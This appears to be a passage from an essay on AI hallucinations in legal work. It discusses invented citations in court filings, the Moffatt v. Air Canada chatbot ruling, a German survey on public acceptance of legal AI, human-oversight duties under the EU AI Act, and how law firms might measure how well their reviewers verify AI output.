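Another objection in the critique is that legal AI shouldn't be judged by general chatbots, because they are the wrong tool for legal research. But a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in specialized legal research tools. Those tools are now old, so current rates may be much lower, but the invented quotations in *Farris* came from a specialized tool in use after August 2025.

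### Clients and consumers

Customers don't have a lawyer's duty to check. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in British Columbia, the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. As Blanchard and colleagues explain, the tribunal held the airline responsible for the error, even though another part of its website stated the policy correctly. The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have had to check one part of the site against another.

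The ruling makes the company pay for its chatbot's error, and the company can correct the chatbot for everyone. This gives companies a reason to check their chatbots' answers, whereas a general warning that a chatbot may be wrong leaves the checking to each user. But the case concerned a company's chatbot describing the company's own policy, so the ruling might not help a tenant who asks a general chatbot about eviction and misses a deadline. People who take a chatbot's legal research to court without a lawyer can face penalties too. Elrod cites a Mississippi case in which a judge made such a person pay the other side's costs of responding to fabricated citations.

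Members of the public disagree about whether to use AI for legal problems. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 survey of 488 German adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and education. Participants read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each consult an AI about their dispute, and another AI then proposes a settlement without a human judge. On average, participants leaned slightly toward agreeing that the benefits outweighed the risks, with scores of about 3.3 out of 5 for both the advice and the settlement. They mentioned errors by the AI more often than any other risk.

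Some people refused to use AI for this purpose. One said they would never rely on it in a legal dispute and would rather find the information themselves or ask someone who knew the subject. Others wanted its help within limits, and suggested that a person should check its advice first, that it could point out things people had overlooked, or that a judge should always make the final decision in court.

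Both groups were reacting to a story, and the survey didn't test whether they could recognize a wrong answer, so the second group may only sound more discriminating. People who thought AI made fair and trustworthy recommendations were more willing to accept the risks. How much people said they knew about AI and how often they used it made no clear difference. Acceptance therefore seems to depend more on a general opinion of AI than on experience of where it fails. Refusal may be sensible for someone who can afford a lawyer, but much less so for someone whose alternative is no advice.

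### What the EU asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach from the courts. It doesn't tell people to verify every answer. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
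- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it

The first of these is close to what calibrated trust requires, since an overseer who knows where a system is weak can focus her checks there. The Act requires a fixed check in only one case. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognizes faces, before anyone acts on it.

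Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In Skitka's flight simulation, even people who had been taught about such errors followed many of the automated aid's wrong instructions.

The Act covers only part of the legal use of AI. Kieslich and colleagues explain that a system that helps judges or settles disputes counts as high-risk, but a chatbot that gives a tenant legal advice does not. The tenant therefore has no trained overseer and must supervise the chatbot herself. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as the courts.

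### When a duty becomes a formality

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge for invented and misquoted authorities in an emergency motion. Wilbur reports that the firm told lawyers in training to "trust nothing and verify everything", and that its manual required them to check all AI output independently. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* adds that lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use AI, and that the firm tracked whether they did.

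The lawyers who prepared the motion did not follow the firm's AI policy. The firm's ordinary citation review then missed the errors, and the opposing lawyers found them. The case shows that a firm can record that everyone has taken the training without knowing whether anyone has checked a particular document. One motion can't show how well the policy usually works, since the firm may have caught many other invented citations before filing.

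A signed certificate has the same weakness. A lawyer can sign in good faith after glancing at a brief and thinking it looked fine, or after confirming that every case exists without reading any of them. In *Whiting*, the court ordered the lawyers to supply better evidence, a copy of every authority they had cited with any quoted passages highlighted. A lawyer who prepared such copies before filing would find any invented quotations because she would have no passage to highlight, though she could still misread what a case decided.

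A lawyer can obey a duty to check everything without calibrated trust. The duty is the same whether the tool invents one citation in five or one in 5,000, and the lawyer doesn't need to know which citations are doubtful. It is reasonable to require lawyers to confirm that every cited case exists, because each lookup takes seconds and one invented case can ruin an appeal. Misdescribed cases and weak arguments take longer to find, so a lawyer with limited time needs some sense of where the AI tends to go wrong.

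She could get that sense by recording the results of the compulsory checks. If she found errors in two of 200 citations to well-known cases and in 12 of 100 citations to obscure ones, she would know to read the obscure cases especially closely. A firm could also plant a few false citations in practice drafts to measure how many its reviewers miss. With these records, the firm could estimate its own error and detection rates, which no database of court decisions can provide.
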